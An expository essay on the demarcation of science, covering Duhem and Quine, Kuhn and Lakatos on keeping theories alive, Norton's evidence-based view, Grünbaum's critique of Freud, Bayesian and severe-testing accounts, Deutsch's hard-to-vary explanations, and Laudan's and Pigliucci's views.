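Some hypotheses can be tested with fewer additional assumptions. Gillies (1995) points out in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* that astronomers can refute Kepler's claim that a planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus by recording enough positions that do not fit such an ellipse. They cannot refute Newton's first law, which says that a body keeps a constant velocity unless a force acts on it, in the same way, because if a body speeds up for no visible reason, one can always suppose that an invisible force is acting on it.

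Duhem himself restricted his argument to physics. He thought that a physiologist who cuts a nerve root, expecting the animal to lose movement but keep sensation, can watch what happens, whereas a physicist can't read an instrument without relying on theory. Gillies thinks Duhem put the limit in the wrong place, and examples from medicine support his view. A physician who believes that too much blood causes a certain fever might bleed a patient, who then dies. The physician can conclude that his theory is wrong, but he can also conclude that he bled the patient too late or too little, or that the patient had a different fever.

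Duhem held that where logic leaves a choice open, scientists have to use "good sense". They may reasonably prefer a small correction to abandoning a theory that explains a great deal, but at some point it becomes childish to keep repairing a failing theory. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot defended Newton's theory that light consists of projectiles for years by adding one hypothesis after another, and gave up after Foucault's experiment. Logic did not compel him to give up, but Duhem thought he would have lacked good sense if he had continued.

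Duhem admitted that good sense is vague, that both sides in a quarrel usually claim it, and that vanity interferes with it. Gillies recounts that Duhem himself rejected atoms, Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, and Einstein's relativity, which he dismissed in a 1915 wartime booklet as an aberration of the German mind. Since even Duhem, who described good sense so well, often failed to exercise it, telling scientists to use it will not settle many disputes.

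### Quine's wider version

The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He held that we test science as a whole against experience, and wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one changes enough elsewhere. Someone could keep a statement that an observation contradicts by claiming to have hallucinated, or even by changing the laws of logic. He also held that any statement could be revised. Some physicists had already proposed giving up the logical law that every statement is either true or false, to simplify quantum mechanics.

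Duhem and Quine disagreed about how much a test puts in question, although philosophers often speak of "the Duhem-Quine thesis". Duhem had in mind a limited group of physical hypotheses and exempted mathematics and logic, while Quine exempted nothing. Gillies objects to Quine's view that when Adams and Le Verrier worked on Uranus, they used many assumptions, but not the assumption that bees make honey from nectar. So a group of assumptions far smaller than the whole of science can be tested.

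Quine later called his early statement "needlessly strong" and said that a test needs only a group of sentences large enough to imply something observable. Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, argues that this was only a change of emphasis. Whether or not Verhaegh is right, the concession answers the point about the bees.

Adolf Grünbaum, the philosopher who had corrected Popper on the shrinking of moving bodies, attacked the claim that some change of assumptions will always save a theory. Nobody has shown that a suitable change always exists. One can always save a claim by redefining its words, as when a man who holds that buttermilk is deadly uses "buttermilk" to mean arsenic, but we learn little about science from this. In a 1962 letter quoted by Verhaegh, Quine replied that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial".

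Quine's admission limits the importance of the logical point. Elliott Sober gives the example of a woman who gets an unwelcome result from a pregnancy test. She could, without contradiction, decide that such tests are unreliable, but a single result gives her no reason to think so, and she would need a different experiment to find out. Scientists can likewise test many of their auxiliary assumptions separately. Popper argued similarly against Duhem that the past successes of theories help scientists judge which part of a system a refutation concerns. Newton's laws had worked for the other planets, so it was sensible to suspect first that the list of planets was incomplete. The same reasoning misled astronomers about Mercury, so it is only a guide.

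### Astronomers had puzzles, astrologers had excuses

Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists are usually right not to question their main theory when a prediction fails. In what he called *normal science*, researchers share a *paradigm*, a body of theory, methods and model solutions that they absorb in training, and they solve puzzles within it. Bárdos and Tuboly explain that on this view a failure counts against the researcher, not the paradigm. A puzzle that goes unsolved for long enough becomes an anomaly, and anomalies can lead to a crisis and a revolution. Uranus's orbit was a puzzle within normal science. Le Verrier used Newton's laws to find out what was pulling on Uranus and was not testing the laws themselves.

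Kuhn concluded that Popper had mistaken rare revolutions for the whole of science. Popper saw criticism of fundamental theories as the mark of science, but Kuhn wrote that it is "the abandonment of critical discourse that marks the transition to a science". People who argue endlessly about first principles, as philosophers do, never reach the detailed work that could show where a theory fails.

Kuhn used astrology as his test case. Popper had complained that astrologers made their forecasts too vague to refute, but Kuhn pointed out that they had made many definite predictions that failed. Astrologers explained these failures by saying that a person's fortune depended on a great many influences, and on an exact time of birth that clients often got wrong. Kuhn thought these explanations reasonable, and noted that people explain failures in medicine and weather forecasting in much the same way.

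Kuhn thought astronomy was a science even in antiquity and astrology never was, because astrologers had no way to learn from their failures. An astronomer who got the position of Mars wrong could check his arithmetic, measure again, or adjust the circles in his model of the planet's motion, and later observations would show whether he had improved it. An astrologer whose client died in a year of promised good fortune could think of many possible reasons, but he could not find out which was right or how to change his rules.

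Popper replied in 1974 that astrologers solved puzzles too, so Kuhn would have to count astrology as a science. Popper meant by a puzzle a minor problem that does not upset the routine, and casting a horoscope involves plenty of those. His reply is a fair objection to the word "puzzle", but it does not refute Kuhn's comparison, because working out where the planets stood at someone's birth does not explain why a forecast failed.

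Popper complained, with more reason, that Kuhn had replaced a rational criterion of science with a sociological one. If shared training and a steady supply of solvable problems are enough to make a field a science, a community could qualify while studying something that doesn't exist. Popper also pitied Kuhn's normal scientist as a victim of indoctrination and thought such people were a danger to science. Kuhn could answer that Le Verrier was doing normal science when he predicted Neptune's position.

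### Progress and degeneration

Lakatos agreed with Kuhn that scientists hold on to theories that observations contradict, but he also wanted an objective standard for judging when they do this well. He proposed to judge *research programmes*, series of theories that share a "hard core". Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravity form the core of the Newtonian programme. A "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and scientists change these assumptions when a prediction fails, to keep the core. A good programme also has methods for dealing with failed predictions. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian checks how the atmosphere bends its light, works through other possible sources of error, and may end up calculating the position of a new planet.

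In Lakatos's view, contrary evidence can't distinguish good research programmes from bad ones, because every programme always faces some. When Newton published his theory, it could not properly account for the motion of the moon. Walter Kaufmann's experiments contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity in the year it appeared. Physicists who dropped every theory at the first contrary result would have dropped both, and dropping relativity would have been a mistake, since later experiments supported it.

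For Lakatos the difference lies in what the changes to the belt achieve. A programme is *theoretically progressive* if its new versions predict facts that nobody expected, and *empirically progressive* if some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if its supporters only adjust it to fit what they already know. Edmond Halley, for instance, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return, and it did, after both men had died. (Lakatos claimed that Halley had calculated its return to the minute, but Halley gave only the approximate date.)

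Marxism also made bold predictions, according to Lakatos. It predicted that workers would grow poorer, and that socialist countries would have no revolutions and no conflicts of interest with one another. These predictions failed, and Marxists explained each failure afterwards, from the rising in Budapest in 1956 to the quarrel between Russia and China. Popper complained that Marxists had refused to accept refutation. Lakatos thought Newtonians had done the same, so he objected instead that the Marxists' explanations had never led to the discovery of anything new.

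By this standard, both of Le Verrier's rescues were theoretically progressive, since each predicted an unknown planet, but only the first was empirically progressive. This description seems right, but no one could have given it in 1859, because it depends on the result of the search for the second planet.

Lakatos complained that under Popper's criterion, a theory can be scientific without "a shred of evidence in its favour" and pseudo-scientific even if all the evidence supports it, so one could classify a theory without looking at any facts. He thought this absurd, since people admire science for its success in finding things out.

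Popper could answer that he judged a theory's merit by its corroboration, not its falsifiability. The two men therefore agreed more than Lakatos acknowledged about which theories deserve respect, and disagreed partly about the meaning of "scientific". That disagreement still matters because Popper could classify a theory as soon as someone proposed it, while Lakatos had to wait for a record of success or failure.

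Lakatos also held that a theory is not refuted until there is a better one. The case of Mercury fits this claim well. For more than fifty years most astronomers tolerated the anomaly in its motion, which became a decisive argument against Newton only when Einstein could explain it. As a general rule, however, the claim would protect any doctrine that has no rival. People can discover that a treatment kills patients before anyone knows what causes the disease, and they should stop using it as soon as they do.

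### How long may one hold on?

Popper did not think scientists should abandon a theory at the first sign of trouble. His rule about added assumptions allowed some rescues, and he used Neptune as an example of a legitimate one. In several later works he went further and defended a certain amount of dogmatism. He argued that critics need something to criticise, and that if a theory's supporters give in too soon, nobody will find out how much it could have explained.

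Parusniková (2019), in *Popperův flirt s dogmatismem* ("Popper's Flirt with Dogmatism"), argues that this concession undermines Popper's philosophy. He had forbidden any rule that shields a statement from falsification, and now he was recommending protection. He did not say how much dogmatism is healthy, how long it should last, or whether the researcher, the team or whoever pays for the work should decide. The Neptune hypothesis is easy to approve of in hindsight because it led to a planet, but nobody knew beforehand that it would. Parusniková adds that by Popper's own account people are born dogmatic. They look for regularities everywhere and cling to the ones they think they have found. A theory's author can be relied on to defend it, so it is criticism that needs encouragement.

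Darrell Rowbottom has suggested requiring a critical spirit of the group instead of each scientist. If one astronomer stubbornly defends Vulcan while another stubbornly defends a change in the law of gravity, each will look for weaknesses in the other's view. Parusniková rejects this suggestion because it makes rationality depend on the psychology and politics of research, which Popper wanted to keep out. It does, but Popper's own appeal to results that others can reproduce already relied on more than one person. Rowbottom's suggestion seems more realistic, provided that the group contains people who disagree.

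Parusniková is right that Popper set no limit on defending a theory. He demanded that each new defence expose the theory to a new test, and Le Verrier met that demand twice, but it can't determine how many failed searches for Vulcan were enough.

Lakatos's account has the same gap, and in his case it matters more. He said that a young programme may need decades before it produces new facts, and that "it is not dishonest to stick to a degenerating programme" and try to revive it, so long as its supporters keep its record public. His friend and fellow philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend asked why, if supporters may wait, they should not wait a little longer. Because Lakatos's standard sets no point at which they must stop, it gives little basis for criticising those who continue.

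Scientists have sometimes been right to persist with a struggling theory. Alfred Wegener proposed in the 1910s that the continents had drifted apart, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A strict thirty-year limit would have ended it too early. But the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder complained in 2018 that colleagues had defended string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, for decades with hardly any experimental results, partly because they found it beautiful. Bárdos and Tuboly remark that string theory looks like a typical degenerating programme in Lakatos's sense. We cannot use his standard to tell whether string theory is more like continental drift or Vulcan.

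Lakatos replied that one can judge a programme to be degenerating in a certain year without telling its supporters to leave it. He thought journals and funding bodies could reasonably refuse to support work on a degenerating programme. This is a fair defence of the standard as a way to compare programmes, and it gives institutions some guidance.

Lakatos's account is less satisfactory as a way to identify pseudo-science. In his 1973 talk he treated "pseudoscientific" and "degenerating" as the same thing. But a programme can degenerate because honest researchers were unlucky, and it may recover. If Wegener's followers had spent the 1930s accommodating known facts without predicting new ones, they would have been doing unsuccessful science, and it would be strange to class them with astrologers.

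## The view that evidence and explanation matter more

Lakatos complained that a theory can count as science under Popper's criterion without any evidence in its favour. Norton would avoid this problem by making evidence the mark of science. Scientists reason *inductively*, drawing conclusions that go beyond what they have observed. In Norton's view, good science differs from bad in how strongly the observations support the conclusions.

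Evidence can support a claim more or less strongly. A great deal of evidence supports the law of conservation of energy, although putting a number on that support would be pointless. Cosmologists have good evidence about the history of the universe, but they do not know what dark matter and dark energy, which make up 95 per cent of its contents, are. Norton therefore expects no sharp line between science and non-science, and thinks that judging a claim takes detailed knowledge of its subject.

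### A disc with a wall of ice

Norton's main complaint about falsifiability is that bad doctrines can easily be falsifiable. In 1865 Samuel Rowbotham argued that the earth is a flat disc with the North Pole at its centre and a wall of ice around the rim. On such a disc, the circles of latitude keep growing south of the equator. The circle at the southern tip of Africa would be more than a third longer than the equator, whereas on a globe it is nearly a fifth shorter. A captain sailing from there to South America would almost certainly notice the difference, so Rowbotham's doctrine is falsifiable.

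Flat-earth theory was therefore falsifiable, and false. Newton's physics also turned out to be false, but Norton thinks it deserves higher standing because it agreed with the evidence available when Newton proposed it, while Rowbotham's theory contradicted evidence that astronomers and surveyors had been gathering for centuries.

Norton makes the same point about dowsing, the practice of searching for underground water by walking over the ground with a stick. Anyone can test a dowser by digging. In 1986 a German government ministry paid for a trial of 500 dowsers, and people argued fiercely over the results. But Norton reports that dowsers have repeatedly failed such tests.

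Calling a doctrine untestable can also backfire. In 1999 the US National Academy of Sciences declared that creation science, which presents divine creation as a scientific theory, "cannot be meaningfully tested". In 2005 supporters of intelligent design, a related doctrine, responded by naming a test. They had argued that the rotating motor that some bacteria use to swim could not have evolved step by step, and they challenged biologists to describe a realistic series of steps. The Academy did so in 2008, and Norton takes this as an admission that the doctrine was falsifiable. A Popperian could reply that the Academy had answered only the claim that no such series exists. The claim that a designer made the motor rules out nothing, since a designer could have worked in any way.

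Reasonable claims can fail Popper's test. Cosmologists base their standard models on the *cosmological principle*, which holds that the universe is roughly uniform over large enough regions. If space is infinite, no observation can refute this, because however large an uneven region is, a larger one might be uniform. Norton thinks it would be silly to call the principle unscientific for that reason. This objection to Popper is weaker than it seems, because cosmologists need to specify a size to apply the principle to the universe we can see, and doing so makes it falsifiable. They might claim, for example, that the universe is uniform over regions a billion light years across.

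### Freud's theory of paranoia

Psychoanalysis, Popper's best-known example of an unfalsifiable theory, may have been a mistaken choice. Grünbaum (2009), in *Popper's fundamental misdiagnosis of the scientific defects of freudian psychoanalysis*, recalls that Popper made it central to his case for falsifiability. Grünbaum had already argued at length in a 1984 book that Freud's theory is testable and that its real defect is a lack of good evidence.

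Freud held that nobody develops paranoid delusions without having repressed homosexual wishes. In a 1994 letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Grünbaum pointed out that this claim rules out paranoia in people who live openly as homosexuals and repress no such wishes, yet some of them become paranoid. Freud's account also requires that the imagined persecutor was originally someone of the patient's own sex, but some patients feel persecuted only by the opposite sex.

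The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose review had provoked the letter, replied that the claim about paranoia was implausible on its face and that little depended on it. He thought Freud's real contribution was a way of understanding particular people that extends the ordinary practice of explaining what people do by what they want and fear. Sass (1998) accepts that the claim about paranoia may be refutable, but holds that many of Freud's other claims yield no refutable predictions.

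Grünbaum's example refutes Popper's statement that no conceivable behaviour could contradict Freud. It does not settle what would refute psychoanalysis as a whole, since an analyst could give up the claim about paranoia and keep the rest. But Duhem's argument shows that physicists can do something similar, so having this option does not show that psychoanalysis has no empirical content.

Grünbaum put more weight on the poor quality of Freud's evidence. The theory of repression assumes that people tend to forget painful experiences *because* they are painful. Supporting this would require comparing how often people forget painful experiences with how often they forget other experiences. Freud offered no such figures, and he admitted that he vividly remembered a childhood humiliation by his father.

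Patients' improvement under analysis was not good evidence either. *The “Tally Argument” and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* describes the classic charge, which Grünbaum took up, that repression and insight are not needed to explain this improvement. Patients may get better because they expect to, as people do when they take a sugar pill. An analyst can also suggest to patients the memories that seem to confirm the theory.

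In Simply Charly's interview *Testing Freud*, Grünbaum declined to call psychoanalysis a pseudo-science because he found the term too vague. The philosopher Frank Cioffi had objected that showing a theory to be testable does not clear it of being pseudo-science, since astrology is testable too. Grünbaum agreed that falsifiability is not enough, because "The moon is made of green cheese" is falsifiable. He thought the useful question was whether a theory has good evidence behind it, whatever one calls it. He may have given up the label too quickly, because supporters of a doctrine with poor evidence mislead people if they present it as established, but not if they admit the evidence is poor.

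### Eight to one

Many philosophers and statisticians have tried to use probabilities to say more precisely how well evidence supports a theory. On the *Bayesian* account, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, an observation favours one theory over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the observation favours the first theory.

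Suppose, for example, that a fever always breaks on one of ten days. A vague doctrine gives each day a probability of 0.1. A precise doctrine gives the seventh day a probability of 0.8 and each of the other nine days about 0.022.

| Day the fever breaks | Vague doctrine | Precise doctrine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.1 | 0.8 | Favours the precise doctrine 8 to 1 |
| Any other given day | 0.1 | about 0.022 | Favours the vague doctrine 4.5 to 1 |

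A Bayesian multiplies the odds held before the observation by this ratio to get the new odds. Someone who thought the two doctrines equally likely would now put the odds at 8 to 1 for the precise one. A sceptic who began at 100 to 1 against it would still be at 12.5 to 1 against. If the next two patients also recovered on the seventh day, and their cases were independent, the sceptic would end up at about 5 to 1 in favour.

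On this view, Popper's insight still holds, but as a matter of degree. The precise doctrine gains a lot from a success because it could easily have failed. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the same point about weather forecasts (recounted in van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022, *A Bayesian perspective on severity*). One forecaster says it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another says it will rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a thirty-day month, the first forecast can come true in 4,060 ways and the second in only one, so the second forecaster's success would be far more impressive.

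Falsification is then the extreme case of evidence against a theory. If the precise doctrine gave the seventh day a probability of 1, a single fever that broke on any other day would refute it. One success would favour it by only 10 to 1 and two successes by 100 to 1, and no number of successes would prove it. Popper started from this asymmetry between refutation and proof.

The arithmetic also shows what is wrong with a doctrine that seems to explain everything. Suppose its supporters say, whichever day the fever breaks, that they had strongly expected it to break that day. If "strongly" means a probability of 0.8, their probabilities for the ten days add up to 8, but they can't add up to more than 1. Adler's followers could explain why a man drowned a child or why he tried to save one, but they could not have confidently predicted both outcomes for the same man.

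Few doctrines state probabilities, so whoever compares them under this account has to supply the numbers, and a generous critic may choose different ones from a hostile critic. The comparison also shows only which doctrine the evidence favors over the other. If every such fever broke on the third day, the vague doctrine would beat the precise one every time and would still be wrong.

The ratio of 8 to 1 also depends on how the observer obtained the case. Suppose a physician who favours the precise doctrine publishes only the cases that ended on the seventh day. Every published case will then fit with a probability of 1, whichever doctrine is true, so none will favour either doctrine. Bayesians can allow for this selection if they know about it. Other philosophers think the method of testing should have been central from the start.

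### Tests that could have gone badly

In *Beyond Probabilism and Performance*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) holds that data agreeing with a claim are no evidence for it if the method would almost certainly have produced that agreement anyway. A claim is supported only if it passes a *severe* test, one that would probably have exposed the error if the claim were false. The word "severe" is Popper's, but Mayo thinks he never adequately defined it.

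Her cautionary tale is a series of cancer trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010. More than a hundred patients signed up for chemotherapy chosen by a statistical model to suit their tumours. The researchers were supposed to check the model on samples they had not used to build it, but they left out the samples that fitted badly, more than half of the total. When two statisticians at another cancer centre kept the samples used to build the model separate from those used to check it, the model did no better than chance. The claim that the model worked was falsifiable, but the original check had almost no chance of falsifying it.

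The same data can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. Van Dongen and colleagues work through Mayo's example of a water plant that may be discharging water hot enough to harm the life around it. The water is normally about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 is an emergency. Engineers take a hundred measurements and get an average of 152, in conditions where such averages typically differ from the true temperature by about one degree.

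- *The water is hotter than 150 degrees.* If this were false, the engineers would have got a lower average about 97 per cent of the time. The claim has passed a severe test.
- *The water is hotter than 153 degrees.* If its true temperature were exactly 153, they would have got an average of 152 or less only about 16 per cent of the time. The data give no good reason to declare an emergency.

Mayo applies this standard to inquiries rather than theories. If a theory is falsifiable but the people studying it use methods that could never show it to be false, the inquiry is at fault. This removes much of the difficulty over whether Popper's criterion concerns statements or conduct. It also suits historians, who can ask what a particular investigator did to find out whether he was wrong.

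Severe testing also offers a way around Duhem's problem. In *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, Mayo (2018) describes research on a group of brain diseases that includes kuru, which spread among the Fore people of New Guinea when they ate their dead. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. The agent in these diseases survived boiling, ultraviolet light and hospital disinfectants, which destroy viruses and bacteria, but substances that destroy proteins inactivated it. If it had contained nucleic acid, at least one of the treatments it survived should have worked. The biologist Stanley Prusiner concluded that it was a protein alone, and won a Nobel prize for the discovery in 1997. Researchers did not have to list every assumption behind their work, because the results of several independent treatments supported the same conclusion.

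Van Dongen and colleagues object that Mayo's definition leaves out the boldness of the claim, which Popper cared about. They also argue that a test is severe only in comparison with some alternative. Suppose someone claims that 90 per cent of swans are white. One white swan is enough to decide between this claim and the claim that all swans are black, but a large sample is needed to decide between it and the claim that fewer than 80 per cent are white. They are right about the comparison, and Mayo's own calculation for the water plant uses one, since it works out what would happen at exactly 153 degrees.

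Mayo thinks a claim needs a good test even when it is highly probable. Long before 2012, physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed, but they had not tested the claim well until that year.

### A kilogram of grass

The physicist David Deutsch also thinks falsifiability is too easy to achieve, but he faults bad testable claims for lacking a good explanation rather than for lacking evidence. In *The Fabric of Reality*, he considers the claim that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold, which would be easy to test. He guesses that nobody has tested it or ever will, and he thinks that is right, because the claim comes with no account of how grass could cure a cold. Changing the plant or the amount would produce endless similar claims, and researchers could never test them all.

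Deutsch concludes that scientists reject most false theories without any experiment, because they are bad explanations. He also does not think that prediction is the aim of science. He imagines an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. If engineers described a new spaceship to it, the oracle could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but the engineers would still have to work out why and design a better one.

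According to Deutsch (2011), in *The Reach of Explanations*, a good explanation is *hard to vary*, meaning that one can't change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. In a Greek myth, winter comes because Persephone must return each year to her husband Hades in the underworld, and her mother Demeter, goddess of the harvest, grieves and lets the earth grow cold. The myth is testable, because if Demeter's grief chills the whole world, winter should come everywhere at once, yet Australia has summer while Greece has winter. But a Greek who learned this could have said that Demeter drives the warmth away from herself, so that it goes south. Some other story about some other god could also replace the marriage and the grief and explain winter equally well.

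The modern explanation of the seasons is that the earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and receives its rays more directly. Every detail of this explanation matters. The tilt also explains why the sun stands higher in summer, and anyone can check with a lamp that a surface warms less when light strikes it at a slant. If travellers had found summer in both hemispheres at once, nobody could have saved the theory by adjusting the tilt.

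Deutsch's demand excludes some claims that falsifiability allows. A prophet who says that the world will end next Tuesday makes a testable claim. On Wednesday he may honestly abandon it and choose a new date, accepting the refutation as Popper asked but learning nothing from it.

A claim may be worth testing even without an explanation. Bakers and brewers used yeast for thousands of years without knowing that it was alive. If a village doctor noticed that most of her patients lost their colds the day after eating grass, it would be reasonable for her to try grass on others, even if she had no idea why it worked. In fact, the grass cure has neither an explanation nor a single suggestive case, so it is not worth testing. A Bayesian would give it a very low prior probability, because it shares a small total probability with countless equally arbitrary cures.

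Deutsch (2016) distinguishes good explanations from true ones in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*. An explanation's truth doesn't change, but its quality depends on what people know at the time. An explanation is bad if it seems not to account for what it should explain, if it conflicts with other good explanations, or if its supporters could easily adapt it to account for anything. So a good explanation can be false, and Deutsch thinks one can judge whether an explanation is hard to vary by the knowledge of its own day, without knowing how things turned out.

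This works for the myth. An Athenian who had never heard of Australia could have noticed that nothing about the weather explained why winter needed a marriage rather than a war. Other cases are harder. Asaph Hall accounted for Mercury's motion by slightly changing the power of the distance in Newton's law of gravity. One could argue that this made Newton's law easy to vary, since Hall changed a single number and kept everything else. But one could also call the law hard to vary, because a force that spreads out evenly in all directions should weaken with exactly the square of the distance, and Hall's only reason for the odd decimals was that they fitted. An astronomer who took the second view would have been right to reject Hall's law, but might also have wrongly concluded that Newton's law was safe.

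People can therefore apply Deutsch's standard without hindsight when an explanation's details are plainly arbitrary. In less clear cases, the judgement depends on which alternatives people have thought of, and an explanation may look hard to vary only because nobody has tried very hard to vary it. The safest procedure is to ask its supporters which details they could change, and what else would have to change with them, before the next result comes in.

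### What Popper's defenders can answer

Popperians have long objected to making support the mark of science, because if Hume was right about induction, no evidence can make a theory well supported. Deutsch agrees with Popper and denies that a successful prediction ever supports a theory. He notes that before the year 2000 he had seen thousands of calendars, all showing years that began with "19". He still expected to see "20" on the first of January, because he knew how calendars work.

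Norton holds that Hume's problem has no solution as long as people look for universal rules of induction. He thinks there are none, and that facts about each subject determine which inferences are sound. A chemist can measure the melting point of one pure sample of a metal and infer it for all others, because samples of the same element have the same melting point. A Popperian will ask how anyone learned that they do, and the answer will involve further inductions. Norton thinks his account dissolves Hume's problem, but it seems instead to divide it into many smaller ones.

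Hume's problem also affects Popper's followers. Norton recalls an argument by Popper's contemporary Hans Reichenbach that refutation itself relies on induction. Refuting a theory requires accepting an observation that might be mistaken, and replacing the theory requires judging which of many new guesses is the most promising. Mayo (2006) adds that Popperians recommend theories that have survived severe tests, yet feel bound to deny that such tests are reliable. If they have no reason to think that a severe test tends to expose errors, it is hard to see why anyone should run one. Hume's problem therefore gives no reason to prefer Popper's account to Norton's.

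A better reply is that Popper meant falsifiability to identify claims that observation could contradict, not to rank theories by their evidence. He used corroboration to compare how theories had fared in tests. He could say that flat-earth theory is falsifiable and has failed its tests, and that its remaining defenders break his rules of conduct. Mayo, who finds falsifiability as usually understood "both too strong and too weak", agrees that Popper did not think it was enough by itself.

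This reply largely answers the objections to Popper based on the flat earth, dowsing and the grass cure. But if falsifiability only identifies claims that can be tested, nobody can use it alone to expose a pseudo-science, though Popper seemed to promise this in his 1953 lecture. The critic has to look at the evidence and at how people treated it, much as Norton recommends.

Norton concedes that unfalsifiability can be a warning sign, because it sometimes shows that a claim has no connection with experience. For example, some cosmologists might propose that there was a universe before the big bang and that nothing could have passed from it into ours. If they were right, no evidence of that universe could ever reach us. Norton would not call this proposal responsible empirical science, but he would not class it with stories about aliens building the pyramids.

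At other times, a claim becomes unfalsifiable because its supporters are avoiding the evidence. By the early twentieth century, physicists knew enough about electricity, magnetism and gravity to see that none of them could pull a dowser's stick towards water. In 1911 the physicist William Barrett, who also investigated psychic phenomena, proposed that dowsers find water by clairvoyance. Since nobody knew how clairvoyance would work, physics could no longer count against dowsing. Field trials still could, unless dowsers blamed every dry well on a lapse in their clairvoyance.

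## The view that no single test will do

Norton judges a doctrine by its evidence. The American philosopher Larry Laudan thought that once people have settled how good the evidence is, nothing important is left to ask. In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), he argued that philosophers had found no criterion that separates science from everything else, and that people should stop using the words "pseudo-science" and "unscientific".

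### Laudan's case for giving up

Philosophers have sought a criterion since Aristotle, who held that scientific knowledge is certain and explains why things happen. A shipbuilder knows that sealed wood floats, but a scientist can also derive this from first causes. Medieval astronomers were craftsmen by that standard, since they only looked for models that matched the planets' observed positions. Galileo and Newton dropped the demand for causes but still claimed certainty. By the middle of the nineteenth century most thinkers accepted that any scientific theory might need correcting, so certainty could no longer be the mark of science. Philosophers then appealed to "the scientific method" but could not agree on what it was. So when late nineteenth-century scientists attacked homeopaths, spiritualists and phrenologists, they had no agreed account of what these people were doing wrong.

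Laudan held that a good criterion should classify the clear cases correctly and be precise enough to apply. It should also identify a difference in how well founded scientific and other beliefs are. Scientists may know more mathematics than other people, for example, but that alone is no reason to believe them.

Laudan also wanted conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for being a science. Every science meets a necessary condition, so philosophers could reject astrology for failing one, but they could not certify physics for meeting it, since other subjects might meet it too. They could certify physics if it met a sufficient condition, which only sciences meet, but astrology might fail that condition and still be a science. Laudan's example was the dispute over creation science in American schools, where its opponents wanted to say both that evolutionary theory is science and that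 creation science is not.

This demand is stronger than the example requires, because one condition could be sufficient and a different one necessary. If evolutionary theory met the sufficient condition and creation science failed the necessary one, both statements would be justified. Philosophers could leave undecided the cases that met the necessary condition but not the sufficient one.

Laudan's objections to the proposed criteria are harder to answer. He complained that falsifiability counts a crank's claims as scientific if the crank can name an observation that would change his mind. Being well tested is no better as a criterion, because a physicist's new conjecture may be untested, while carpenters have good evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint. Progress doesn't separate science from other fields either. Literary critics and military strategists can claim to know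 more than their predecessors did a century ago, and Laudan tentatively judged that acoustics made little or no progress between 1750 and 1780.

If being scientific is a matter of degree, physics could count as more scientific than astrology because it is more testable. Laudan objected that Popper's theory allows such comparisons only when one theory entails the other, as the hypothesis that planets move in circles entails that they move in ellipses. This objection leaves out Popper's other measure, the number of observations needed to refute a theory, though it is hard to see how anyone would count them for astrology. Laudan argued more convincingly that being easier to test does not make a theory more worthy of belief.

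He concluded that the sciences are probably too varied to share a distinctive virtue. Not all scientific theories are well tested, and not all have predicted surprising facts. He admitted that he could not prove a criterion impossible, but he thought that philosophers had confused what makes a belief scientific with what makes it well founded, and that only the second matters.

Many philosophers came to agree with him that science has no universal criterion. Bárdos and Tuboly cite a 1997 survey of 176 members of the Philosophy of Science Association, in which 89 per cent held this view.

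### Games, species and sciences

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a volume of replies to Laudan with reviving the subject. Massimo Pigliucci, a biologist and philosopher who co-edited the volume, wrote its opening chapter, *The Demarcation Problem* (2013). He accepts that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines science, but he denies that this makes the concept useless.

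He relies on an idea from Wittgenstein's later work. Wittgenstein compared games to the members of a family, some of whom share a nose and others a way of walking, though there need not be any feature they all share. Solitaire has no opponent, for example, and many games need neither a ball nor a board. People still learn the word "game" from examples and use it without difficulty. Biologists are in a similar position with species. They often define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another, but this does not work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing. Biologists have argued about the definition for generations while continuing to classify animals and plants.

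Pigliucci roughly ranks fields on two scales, the amount of evidence they have and the quality of their theory. Particle physics and evolutionary biology rank high on both. String theory has sophisticated mathematics but hardly any evidence, and many social sciences have plenty of evidence but no complete theory. Astrology ranks very low on both scales, because it has failed properly controlled tests and its theory conflicts with physics and astronomy.

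The map is helpful, but accepting it means accepting much of Laudan's view. Placing a field on it involves asking how well supported and how coherent the field's claims are, which is close to what Laudan said people should ask. The remaining disagreement is largely over whether "pseudo-science" is a useful name for the bottom corner.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuel Schindler has raised a more basic objection to family resemblance. Resemblances cannot show that something belongs to a kind until one knows which resemblances matter. Astrologers, like astronomers, use planetary tables and careful calculation. To say that these similarities do not make astrology a science, one needs some prior idea of what is important about science. Wittgenstein's account may describe how people use a word, but it is little help to two people who disagree about a new case.

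### Seventy criteria

Many philosophers have tried to say which features matter by drawing up lists. Hansson published one in 1983 with seven signs of pseudo-science:

- Supporters believe that certain people have a special ability to tell what is true.
- They rely on experiments that others cannot repeat with the same result.
- They pick examples that are not typical.
- They do not test the theory, although they could.
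- They ignore observations that conflict with it.
- They arrange tests so that the theory cannot fail.
- They give up good explanations without replacing them, so that more remains unexplained than before.

A list of criteria can cover many ways of going wrong, and a field need not be ruled unscientific for a single fault. Palaeontologists, for example, cannot rerun an extinction, but they can look for fossils that would show their account of it is wrong.

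Published lists of criteria differ from one another. In 2017 Angelo Fasce collected 70 criteria from 21 such lists. That is too many to use, and choosing among them requires some view of what science is, which the list was supposed to provide.

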